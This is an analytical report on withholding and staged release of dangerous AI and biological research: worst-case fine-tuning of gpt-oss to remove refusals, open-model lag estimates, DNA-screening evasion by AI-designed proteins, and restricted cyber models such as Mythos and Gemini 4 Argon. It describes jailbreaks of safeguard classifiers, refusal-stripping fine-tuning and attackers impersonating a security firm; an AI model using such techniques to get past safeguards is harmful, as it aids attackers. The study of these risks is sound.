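Developers of other open models had usually reported how often the model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that such figures describe the released version, which a determined attacker will retrain. So OpenAI retrained the larger model before deciding on the release. Additional training brought refusals close to zero without much loss of ability. The team then tried to make one version as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking.

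OpenAI imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and at least a million dollars for computing, but who couldn't have built a comparable model from scratch. It also used its best internal training methods, which few real attackers could match.

In biology, the retrained model beat OpenAI's o3, a hosted model, by one point on one of the company's four main tests and did worse on the others. It was still worse than the human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528, an open model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold, so the comparison with o3 was a check on absolute risk. The comparison with open models was a check on marginal risk.

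The second check shows how quickly a baseline can change. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528. Two more Chinese open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out partway through. OpenAI added them and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, a more reassuring result than before, although gpt-oss hadn't changed.

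Wallace and colleagues retrained their own model, gpt-oss, to measure its worst case, but tested the rival models without retraining them. The true marginal risk of gpt-oss was therefore probably smaller than the scores suggest.

Training for cyberattacks achieved little. The team used 264 hacking puzzles from competitions, but the retrained model still scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level ones. Neither model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Most failures came from misjudging time limits, mishandling tools or giving up too early on a promising approach, rather than from a lack of security knowledge. In 2025, developers were working hard to remove these general weaknesses for commercial reasons. A later model that is better at long tasks could therefore be much better at hacking without any special training.

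### The outside review and the decision

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to criticise the method. They made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers marked as urgent. Among other changes, OpenAI added training data on faulty laboratory procedures and a new test that models couldn't have seen online.

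The review was narrower than it looks from those numbers. Proposals had to be achievable within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea (METR, 2025). It worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI before publishing. OpenAI asked it to remove one reference to an unpublished draft, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

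METR's remaining complaint is about the threshold for calling a model High. It had asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI answered that it decides through a "holistic process". Later the company said it had internal thresholds for biology, fixed in advance, but it didn't disclose them, so outsiders can follow how it obtained its test scores but can't tell how high a score would have stopped the release. This matters because the margin was thin. The older model o3 had already passed the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so the decision depended heavily on the fourth, which is about errors in laboratory procedures. One reviewer recommended dropping that test as unrealistic, but OpenAI reasonably kept it because nothing else measured the same skill.

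OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained models stayed below High in both areas, and the company released gpt-oss under a permissive licence. It did not release the retrained versions and described their training only in outline. Wallace and colleagues consider the added risk small but call their results noisy. They also concede the objection about increments, and advise developers to assess absolute risk too, in case a series of releases reaches a dangerous level "without any clear step change improvements". The evidence supports the decision fairly well for the models of August 2025, but it does not justify releasing open weights in general. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High.

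### How far open models trail closed ones

A developer deciding whether to withhold a model needs to know how soon an open one will match it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and the lag grows daily until a better open model appears.

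Government testers have looked more closely at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open models with earlier closed ones on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, which is part of NIST, has tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026.

| Estimate | Ability | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
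|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | Best open models since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, 2026 | Overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
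| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the figure from private tests may be more accurate.

It isn't clear whether the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models is closing. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, and its 2026 figure is clearly smaller. But it warns that two closed models made unusually large jumps in April 2026, and that open models may not match them on the same schedule. Epoch AI's longer estimate in October would fit that warning, although the two groups use different tests.

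Safeguards on the open models are weak. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. It is also cheap to run. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed models in the comparison.

In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that such progress had overtaken the debate about Anthropic's restricted model. "Moot" seems too strong. If open models are four to seven months behind, withholding a closed model gives defenders roughly that long to find and repair flaws before attackers have an unmonitored equivalent. The head start is probably somewhat longer, because the estimates count from a closed model's public release and laboratories often have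 the capability earlier.

How much those months help depends on the harm. A browser maker can fix hundreds of flaws in half a year and deliver the fixes automatically, while a hospital with old equipment may be able to fix very little. The same delay helps less against biological weapons, because new vaccines and better screening of DNA orders would usually take longer than half a year. It helps very little against sexual imagery, because people already have adequate image generators on their laptops and there is no fix to distribute.

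Developers of open models can shorten or extend the delay. In August 2026, Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Z.ai had held back GLM-5.3's weights to finish safety work. Two months later, Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing it, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The overall lag of 93 days may therefore understate how far Kimi trails at hacking, unless somebody can train the ability back in. Moonshot could test this by trying to do so before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

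## Biological design research: withheld methods and tiered access

Biologists have argued about withholding dangerous results for longer than AI developers have, and they have an advisory board, specialist reviewers and journal policies to help them decide. These arrangements mostly developed around experiments on real organisms. AI tools now produce results that exist only on a computer, such as designs for new molecules, and it's harder to tell whether those are dangerous. Since 2022, researchers have tried withholding a method, part of a model's training data, and the details of a flaw in a safety system.

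### The bird flu papers

In autumn 2011, research teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin submitted papers on laboratory-modified H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for people in flu research. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) reviewed the papers for five and a half weeks, over hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. The board advised the journals to publish the conclusions and give the methods and data only to selected scientists.

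The advice wasn't binding, but *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* explains that the journals agreed in principle to redact them if the US government created a way to get the details to researchers who needed them, which it never did. In March 2012 the board considered revised manuscripts and changed its mind. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote for publishing Fouchier's after further revision. According to NIH, the US health research agency that funded both studies, the board had seen clearer manuscripts, unpublished data on the spread of the virus and security information. It also thought the results would help people monitoring flu in the wild. Both papers came out in full that year.

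The board's first advice may still have been right. When it reversed that advice, it was judging different manuscripts with more evidence, and a third of the voters still objected to one of them. But the compromise of sharing details with selected scientists had failed because nobody had the job of selecting them.

Restriction can also hinder useful research. At a 2025 workshop, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University blamed gaps in knowledge about the H5N1 virus now infecting birds and cows on how hard such research has become (National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025)). However, that difficulty probably comes more from limits on doing the experiments than from limits on publishing them.

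### A drug-discovery tool that looked for poisons

A Swiss government laboratory invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to speak at a 2021 conference about how people might misuse AI for drug discovery. The company's software designs molecules and normally avoids those it predicts to be toxic. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two colleagues changed it to favor toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known chemical weapons that weren't in its training data.

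The team made none of the molecules and didn't check whether anyone could. The 40,000 molecules are therefore predictions, and some would probably turn out to be harmless or impossible to produce. The known weapons are stronger evidence, because the software generated them even though they weren't in its training data.

Urbina and colleagues described the idea, the speed and the number of molecules in a 2022 commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They left out details of the method but let the reviewers see them. The Swiss laboratory approved the text before submission, and the editor and reviewers then cut more, according to Ekins's slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. The researchers justified publishing as a warning to their field. They had worked on drug discovery for decades without thinking about misuse, and they expected most of their colleagues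 hadn't either.

The cuts probably gave limited protection. Similar software and data were freely available, according to the commentary, so a malicious reader mainly learned that the idea seemed to work. The warning did reach its intended audience, as the White House contacted the company within weeks and Ekins later spoke to officials who deal with chemical weapons and export controls. But people who wanted to design chemical weapons also got in touch, and Ekins turned them away. In terms of Shevlane and Dafoe's factors, the commentary alerted both defenders and potential attackers to a problem that had no ready solution.

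The journal accidentally put the commentary online before telling the authors, and it was freely available for a month. Ekins told the 2025 workshop that he'd had no training in dual use and no oversight, since he owned the company, and that he probably wouldn't have published if he had foreseen the consequences. Three groups had checked the wording, but nobody outside the project had considered whether to run the experiment.

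### The viruses missing from Evo 2

Evo 2 is a model that learns patterns in DNA much as a language model learns patterns in text. The Arc Institute, a research non-profit in California, released it in February 2025 with its weights, code and training data. It was trained on more than 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*. The developers couldn't monitor people who downloaded the model, so they tried to make it safer by training it without the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants. This should make it bad at predicting how these viruses behave or designing new ones, and the developers' own tests suggested that it did.

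Later tests were less reassuring. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by researchers at Princeton CITP and several other organisations, reports that knowledge the developers tried to exclude may persist inside such models, and that people can recover it with common techniques. Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* that further training could restore some of the missing ability. Both groups measured how well a model predicts the properties of viruses, which is very different from making a virus. The exclusion is best thought of as an obstacle for people with little skill or data, and a developer shouldn't count on it to stop an expert. OpenAI reached much the same conclusion about refusals when it retrained gpt-oss.

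Leaving out data also makes a model less useful to legitimate users. The company EvolutionaryScale removed millions of viral sequences from the training data of its protein model ESM3. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale told the workshop that the model remained useful for most purposes but got worse at some tasks, such as predicting how fit a virus is, which matters to vaccine developers. A vaccine researcher can put the missing knowledge back into an open model, but so can anyone else with the same skills.

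### A flaw in the screening of DNA orders

Researchers who want a piece of DNA usually order it from a company. Many of these companies check who the customer is and use software to compare the order with the sequences of known hazards. These checks follow voluntary guidance. In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft asked whether AI protein design tools could change a toxin's sequence enough to evade the screening software while preserving its structure, and perhaps its effect.

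The work began with a single toxin, as a case study for a workshop. Nearly all of the toxin's rewritten versions passed screening at four companies, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). Jacob Beal, whose team makes one of the screening programs, tested 10,000 variants and said they went through "like a hot knife through butter". A National Security Council biosecurity official who read the draft at the workshop advised Horvitz not to distribute it.

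The full study, done entirely on computers, covered more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins (WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*). AI tools generated the variants, other software estimated which ones were likely to work, and the makers of screening programs tested whether their products flagged them. The makers then improved the programs, and the researchers tested them again.

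| | Screening before the fix | Screening after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| First test, one toxin | Missed almost every variant | – |
| Full study, several screening programs | Some programs were unreliable | Missed 3% on average of the variants judged more likely to work |

The figures for the full study come from Wittmann and colleagues (2024), in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an early version of the paper. They found that some of the programs had been reliable from the start, so the first test doesn't represent the whole industry. The 3% also leaves out variants that probably wouldn't work. Excluding them is sensible because a broken toxin is harmless, but the result then depends on software correctly predicting which variants are broken. Nobody made the proteins to check those predictions. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience, which took part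 in the study, told the workshop that researchers can't make such proteins in a laboratory to "see if they're excellent weapons".

Microsoft borrowed the practice of coordinated disclosure from computer security. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the partners worked confidentially on test methods and patches for ten months and delayed disclosure until DNA companies had widely adopted the patches. *Science* published the study in October 2025. Microsoft describes a two-year confidential project, but the early version of the study had already reported the basic finding in 2024. For most of the final year, the secrecy protected the data and methods more than the existence of the flaw.

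This approach suits DNA screening fairly well, because a few software makers could pass the fix on to many DNA companies. But it can't help with a company that doesn't screen its orders. The industry's screening consortium has more than 40 members, while one speaker at the workshop put the number of DNA synthesis companies worldwide in the hundreds. Some non-members may screen too, but the guidance is voluntary.

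### How the tiered access works

*Science* rejected the first submission because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz wasn't surprised, because the team wanted to prevent the wrong people from reproducing it. After consulting government agencies and biosecurity organisations, Microsoft arranged for the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, to hold the sensitive material.

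IBBIS sorts the material into tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the software itself. Researchers who want any of it must give their name, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a confidentiality clause. IBBIS can release material once the danger has passed, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed such an arrangement.

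The scheme gives scientists who need the details a way to get them, as the journals had asked in 2011. It is also better for science than the handling of the 2022 commentary, whose missing details were available only to its reviewers. A qualified researcher can now ask for the data and code and check the 97% detection rate.

Replication will still be harder than usual. Someone who finds a mistake may be unable to publish the evidence without breaking the agreement, and everyone else would have to trust one side or the other. A professor at a well-known university probably gets approval more easily than an independent researcher or someone at a little-known institute. Valda Vinson, an editor at *Science* who helped approve the scheme, raised a similar concern about fairness at the workshop and suggested asking scientists with fewer resources to help design access rules.

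### Who decides, and who pays

Before the early version came out, reviewers disagreed widely about what it could safely include. Diggans thought their opinions mostly reflected how much risk each could tolerate. The most cautious reviewers had the most influence, because the team kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. This is a poor way to decide, since one nervous reviewer can outweigh any number of others without better evidence.

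EvolutionaryScale had an easier time with its outside experts, who agreed fairly quickly. It had asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks and set aside hypothetical ones. This narrower question may have produced the agreement, but it would be a bad question to ask about a model that people will still be downloading in five years. Diggans wanted shared definitions of an information hazard so that reviewers would be discussing the same thing.

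The IBBIS committee has its own reasons to be cautious, because its members will be blamed if someone they approve later causes harm, whereas hardly anyone will notice if they turn away a good scientist. IBBIS could make excessive caution easier to spot by publishing how many requests it receives, approves and refuses, which wouldn't reveal anything about the data.

Microsoft funded the scheme with an endowment meant to support it permanently. An endowment gives a donor less influence than an annual grant would, which is useful when the donor also carried out the study. But few university laboratories could afford this for one paper. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, told the workshop that academics and small start-ups lack the money for such frameworks and that governments would have to help.

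### Whether the arrangement can grow

So far the scheme covers the material from one unusually well-funded study. Vetting material from many more studies would take people as well as money, and IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on DNA synthesis security. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory also doubted that tiers suit every kind of result. He argued that it is hard to share part of a biological design system, and that once anybody has it, the developer has lost control of it. Confidentiality agreements deter honest people from passing files on, but they can't recover a stolen file.

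Coordinating the fixes may be easier than vetting readers. Screening software has a limited number of makers, most of whom already know one another, while a paper in *Science* has far more possible readers, who are harder to check. *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, by Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi, describes a consortium founded in 2024 that has already handled several possible flaws, including Microsoft's. Ordinary software flaws usually affect one product, but a flaw in DNA screening tends to affect many programs at once, because they rely on the same public data and the same understanding of biology. The consortium has drawn up data-sharing agreements and is setting up a permanent group to handle such flaws.

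Several workshop participants thought that journals were the wrong place to make these decisions. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan, one of the first members of the NSABB, called the publication stage "way too late". After the bird flu dispute, the American Society for Microbiology set up a committee to examine risky papers. The committee has asked for changes but has never rejected a paper on security grounds. Authors who meet resistance at one journal can try another, and many developers of biological AI tools skip journals and post their models online.

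Reviewers who assess papers one at a time can also miss a danger that builds up across several. If one study shows how to get from A to B and another shows how to get from B to C, each may look harmless to its own reviewers. Someone has to consider whether the route from A to C is dangerous, but no journal is responsible for doing so.

### Grading the data

In February 2026, a group including Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, and Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins proposed in *Science* that scientists grade biological data before anyone trains a model on it. AI tools in biology depend heavily on large datasets because researchers don't know the underlying rules well enough to program them directly (National Academies, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, 2025). Controlling a small amount of particularly dangerous data might therefore limit what a model can learn, even when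 computing power and code are easy to get.

The proposal sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels by how much they would help an AI model gain dangerous abilities. Restrictions tighten with each level, and most biological data would stay open. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework, which treats the riskiest data much like sensitive health records.

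The framework can't do much about data that is already public, so it concentrates on new data. It would be more useful if future experiments produced much better information than existing databases contain. This is plausible, because Lynda Stuart of the Fund for Science and Technology said at the 2025 workshop that a lack of suitable data was one reason current tools couldn't carry out the most dangerous tasks. Stuart was more doubtful about releasing a model while withholding part of its data, since a determined person could retrain it on a different dataset. Grading would prevent this only if that dataset were restricted too, including in other countries.

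A more awkward problem is that scientists need data on a new virus most urgently during an outbreak, when a grading system might classify that data as highly dangerous. In January 2020, the open publication of the coronavirus genome let vaccine developers start work within days. A grading system would need an emergency exception that takes effect without waiting for a committee, and somebody would have to decide in advance who can trigger it. The grades could also go out of date as new tools make old data more useful.

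Governments also want more data for AI. The White House's Genesis Mission, announced in late 2025, aims to train AI systems on huge scientific datasets. Tighter control of data can be compatible with wider use. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) complains that American biological data sits in separate, incompatible collections, and proposes managed access as part of a better system. Researchers might accept more checks if passing them once gave them access to many collections.

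NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes grading tools by risk and setting access to each accordingly. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, argue for checking the user, as banks check customers to prevent money laundering. They point out that nobody can reliably predict what a new biological sequence will do, so a filter for dangerous content will miss some threats.

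That criticism also applies to graded data and DNA screening, and it has some support, since the patched programs still miss some sequences. But checks on people can fail too. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001, and he would very likely have passed any check based on qualifications and employer. Vetting would need to include some record of what approved users do with the data, and smaller institutions would need help to pay for it.

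## Claude Mythos Preview and Gemini 4 Argon: models restricted for their hacking ability

AI companies also turned to vetting users in 2026, when their newest general-purpose models became good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Security teams need those skills as much as intruders do. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, and released a model of the same class with safeguards nine weeks later. Google limited Gemini 4 Argon in the same way at the end of September, and released it to the public with safeguards after 13 days. By the end of the year, the companies were mainly restricting versions with fewer safeguards, rather than whole models.

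### The evidence for restricting Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-day flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic described three of its results:

- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely
- a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times
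- several flaws in the core of Linux that, combined, turned an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine

The maintainers had already fixed these flaws, so Anthropic could describe them fairly safely. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash of the description, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the text. Once a flaw is fixed, Anthropic can publish the description, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that the company had it in April. This partly answers a complaint about GPT-2, that outsiders had to take the developer's word for the danger. But until the description is published, outsiders can't tell from the hash whether the flaw is real or serious.

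An attacker who finds a flaw still has to write an exploit for it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that this ability to write exploits worried Anthropic most. Mythos Preview could turn a flaw into a small unauthorised ability, such as changing part of a program's memory, and then combine several of these into a complete attack. Defenders have less need to write exploits than attackers do, because they can often fix a flaw without exploiting it. A working exploit does help to convince a busy engineer that the flaw matters.

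Outside evaluators broadly confirmed the improvement. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as more capable than earlier ones, with the clearest gains in simulated multi-step attacks. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in developing exploits. But the institute's testers found that it couldn't reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

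These results support Anthropic's claims about the model's skill better than its claims about how many flaws it found, since a benchmark can't confirm thousands of separate bug reports. They also suggest that organisations with old or neglected systems were at greater risk than well-defended ones.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and donated $4 million to organisations that support open-source software. The donations may have been more useful than the credits to projects run by volunteers, who have to find time to read the model's reports.

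Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start. It expected other developers to reach the same level soon, and thought some of them might be less careful. It had no plans to release Mythos Preview to everyone, but hoped to offer equally capable models widely once it could block their most dangerous uses. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) called Glasswing a departure from how companies had released proprietary frontier models. Glasswing's partners were supposed to fix security flaws, whereas OpenAI's early partners for GPT-2 studied the model's effects.

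By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organisations from over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), citing the Financial Times, adds that NATO and the EU agency ENISA also got access.

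### One model, two versions

On 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the public. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and only Glasswing partners could use it at first.

The main safeguards on Fable 5 are classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and responses. If a request seems to involve hacking, biology, chemistry or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. The company said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them will usually still get only harmless help.

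Before launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of forbidden tasks, and didn't find one. AISI made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic says ruling out universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, so it keeps records of all use for 30 days to help detect them.

The table shows how access widened. Prices are per million tokens (pieces of words), first for the text a customer sends, then for the text the model writes.

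| 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | Free credits, then $25 and $125 |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 200 organisations | New members had to meet security requirements |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | The public | $10 and $50, with hacking requests diverted to Opus 4.8 |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners | $10 and $50, without the cyber safeguards |
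| 21 August | Mythos 5, inside the product Claude Security | Business customers on Enterprise plans | Scans and suggested patches only |
| 6 October | Mythos 5.1 and other models | Security professionals who pass vetting | Three tiers of access |
| Current | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security teams and life scientists | From $8 and $40 |

The August release was an unusual compromise. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting users instruct the model directly. A Claude Security customer can only choose code to scan and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, which a person must approve. The customer can't ask Mythos 5 for an exploit. This would fall just below ordinary hosted use on Solaiman's gradient, because customers get the results of one task but can't give the model others. A list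 of flaws is still useful to an attacker. Anthropic says customers scan code they own, but that may be hard to check because anyone can copy an open-source program.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the latest public and restricted models still share an underlying model. An organisation outside the vetting programmes can therefore use most of the model's abilities, but cannot fully use the ones that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview.

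### The recall of June 2026

Three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

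Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later tested whether other models could do the same things. Several could find the flaws, and all of them could write the demonstration, including Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. If these results are right, the jailbreak posed very little marginal risk.

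Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, about 100 according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls four days later, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

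Anthropic was able to withdraw Fable 5 from hundreds of millions of people at once because it hosted the model. But in the same recall, the defenders Mythos 5 was meant to help lost access to it. Foreign partners waited longest for access, although attacks on their software could also harm Americans.

The dispute also showed that nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a recall. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic began drafting a scale based on four questions:

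1. How much does the jailbreak add to what existing tools can do?
2. How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
3. How much work does it take to turn the result into an attack?
4. How easily can other people find the technique?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first question. The scale is a sensible way to discuss such cases, but the answer to the first question, like any judgement of marginal risk, depends on what public models can already do. A jailbreak's score will therefore fall as public models get better at hacking.

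### Thirteen days for Gemini 4 Argon

Google had already restricted a smaller security model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, to governments and trusted partners. Google DeepMind (2026) said in July that this would give frontline defenders a head start. On 30 September Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, a far more general model, and again gave defenders first access.

Trusted defenders received Gemini 4 Argon through the Fairwind Program, which Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes as serving a trusted group of cloud customers, government agencies and security partners. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reported that these defenders and Google's own teams would get a version without cyber guardrails. Google checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* requires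 organisations to limit access to their internal security teams and track how employees use the model, and bars them from sharing or reselling it.

Google's evidence was weaker than Anthropic's. Google reported that Argon could find, confirm and patch critical flaws without human help, but the results on finding flaws came from internal tests. Its main example was a flaw that earlier frontier models had missed, which exposed sensitive personal information in software used by hospitals worldwide. Google didn't name the software or say whether anyone had fixed the flaw. Withholding these details is reasonable if the flaw is still open, but Google could have published a hash, as Anthropic did.

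Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google was still adjusting the guardrails with help from early testers and was giving the US government access under a voluntary scheme for checking models before release. It also said it was strengthening safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse.

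*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October. Subscribers to Google's Pro and Ultra plans could use the model in the Gemini app and in Search, according to *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here, and it's not just for coders* (Oberoi, 2026). The thirteen-day delay was far too short for software makers to repair much. It makes more sense as a final test of the guardrails, and any lasting advantage for defenders has to come from the less restricted version.

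### Vetting the person who asks

OpenAI lets security workers apply for fuller use of its models' hacking abilities through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. George Liu enrolled in it and later applied to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* describes the two programmes as similar. In April, by contrast, researchers could use Mythos Preview only if they worked for an organisation that Anthropic had admitted.

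| | Project Glasswing in April | Google's Fairwind Program | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Invited organisations | Organisations that apply and pass a background check | Security workers who apply |
| What they get | A model closed to everyone else | Argon without its cyber guardrails | Fewer limits on security work |
| Main advantage | A small group is easier to supervise | Employers must track use by their staff | Independent researchers can take part |
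| Main weakness | Most defenders are left out | Small organisations may struggle to qualify | An attacker may pose as a researcher |

The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign exploited the last weakness when it got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to be a security firm. A programme that checks identities makes this harder, but a criminal could still use a real researcher's account, and a real researcher could turn to crime. OpenAI's programme also didn't remove pressure to restrict whole models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in June the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI's halted release of September 2026 concerned the model's own conduct rather than misuse.

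### How much repair the time bought

A head start works only if defenders find a flaw, confirm it, write a patch and get users to install it before attackers find the same flaw. AI has made finding flaws far faster. Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and patching them.

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Open-weight models trail the leading models in hacking by roughly four to seven months. If that lag holds, counting from April, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between August and November 2026, or later if that spring's unusually large jumps prove harder to match.

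Repairs have gone much more slowly. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reported on a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Only about 4% of the total were marked as fixed roughly seven months after the launch. At that average rate, fixing the rest would take another 13 years.

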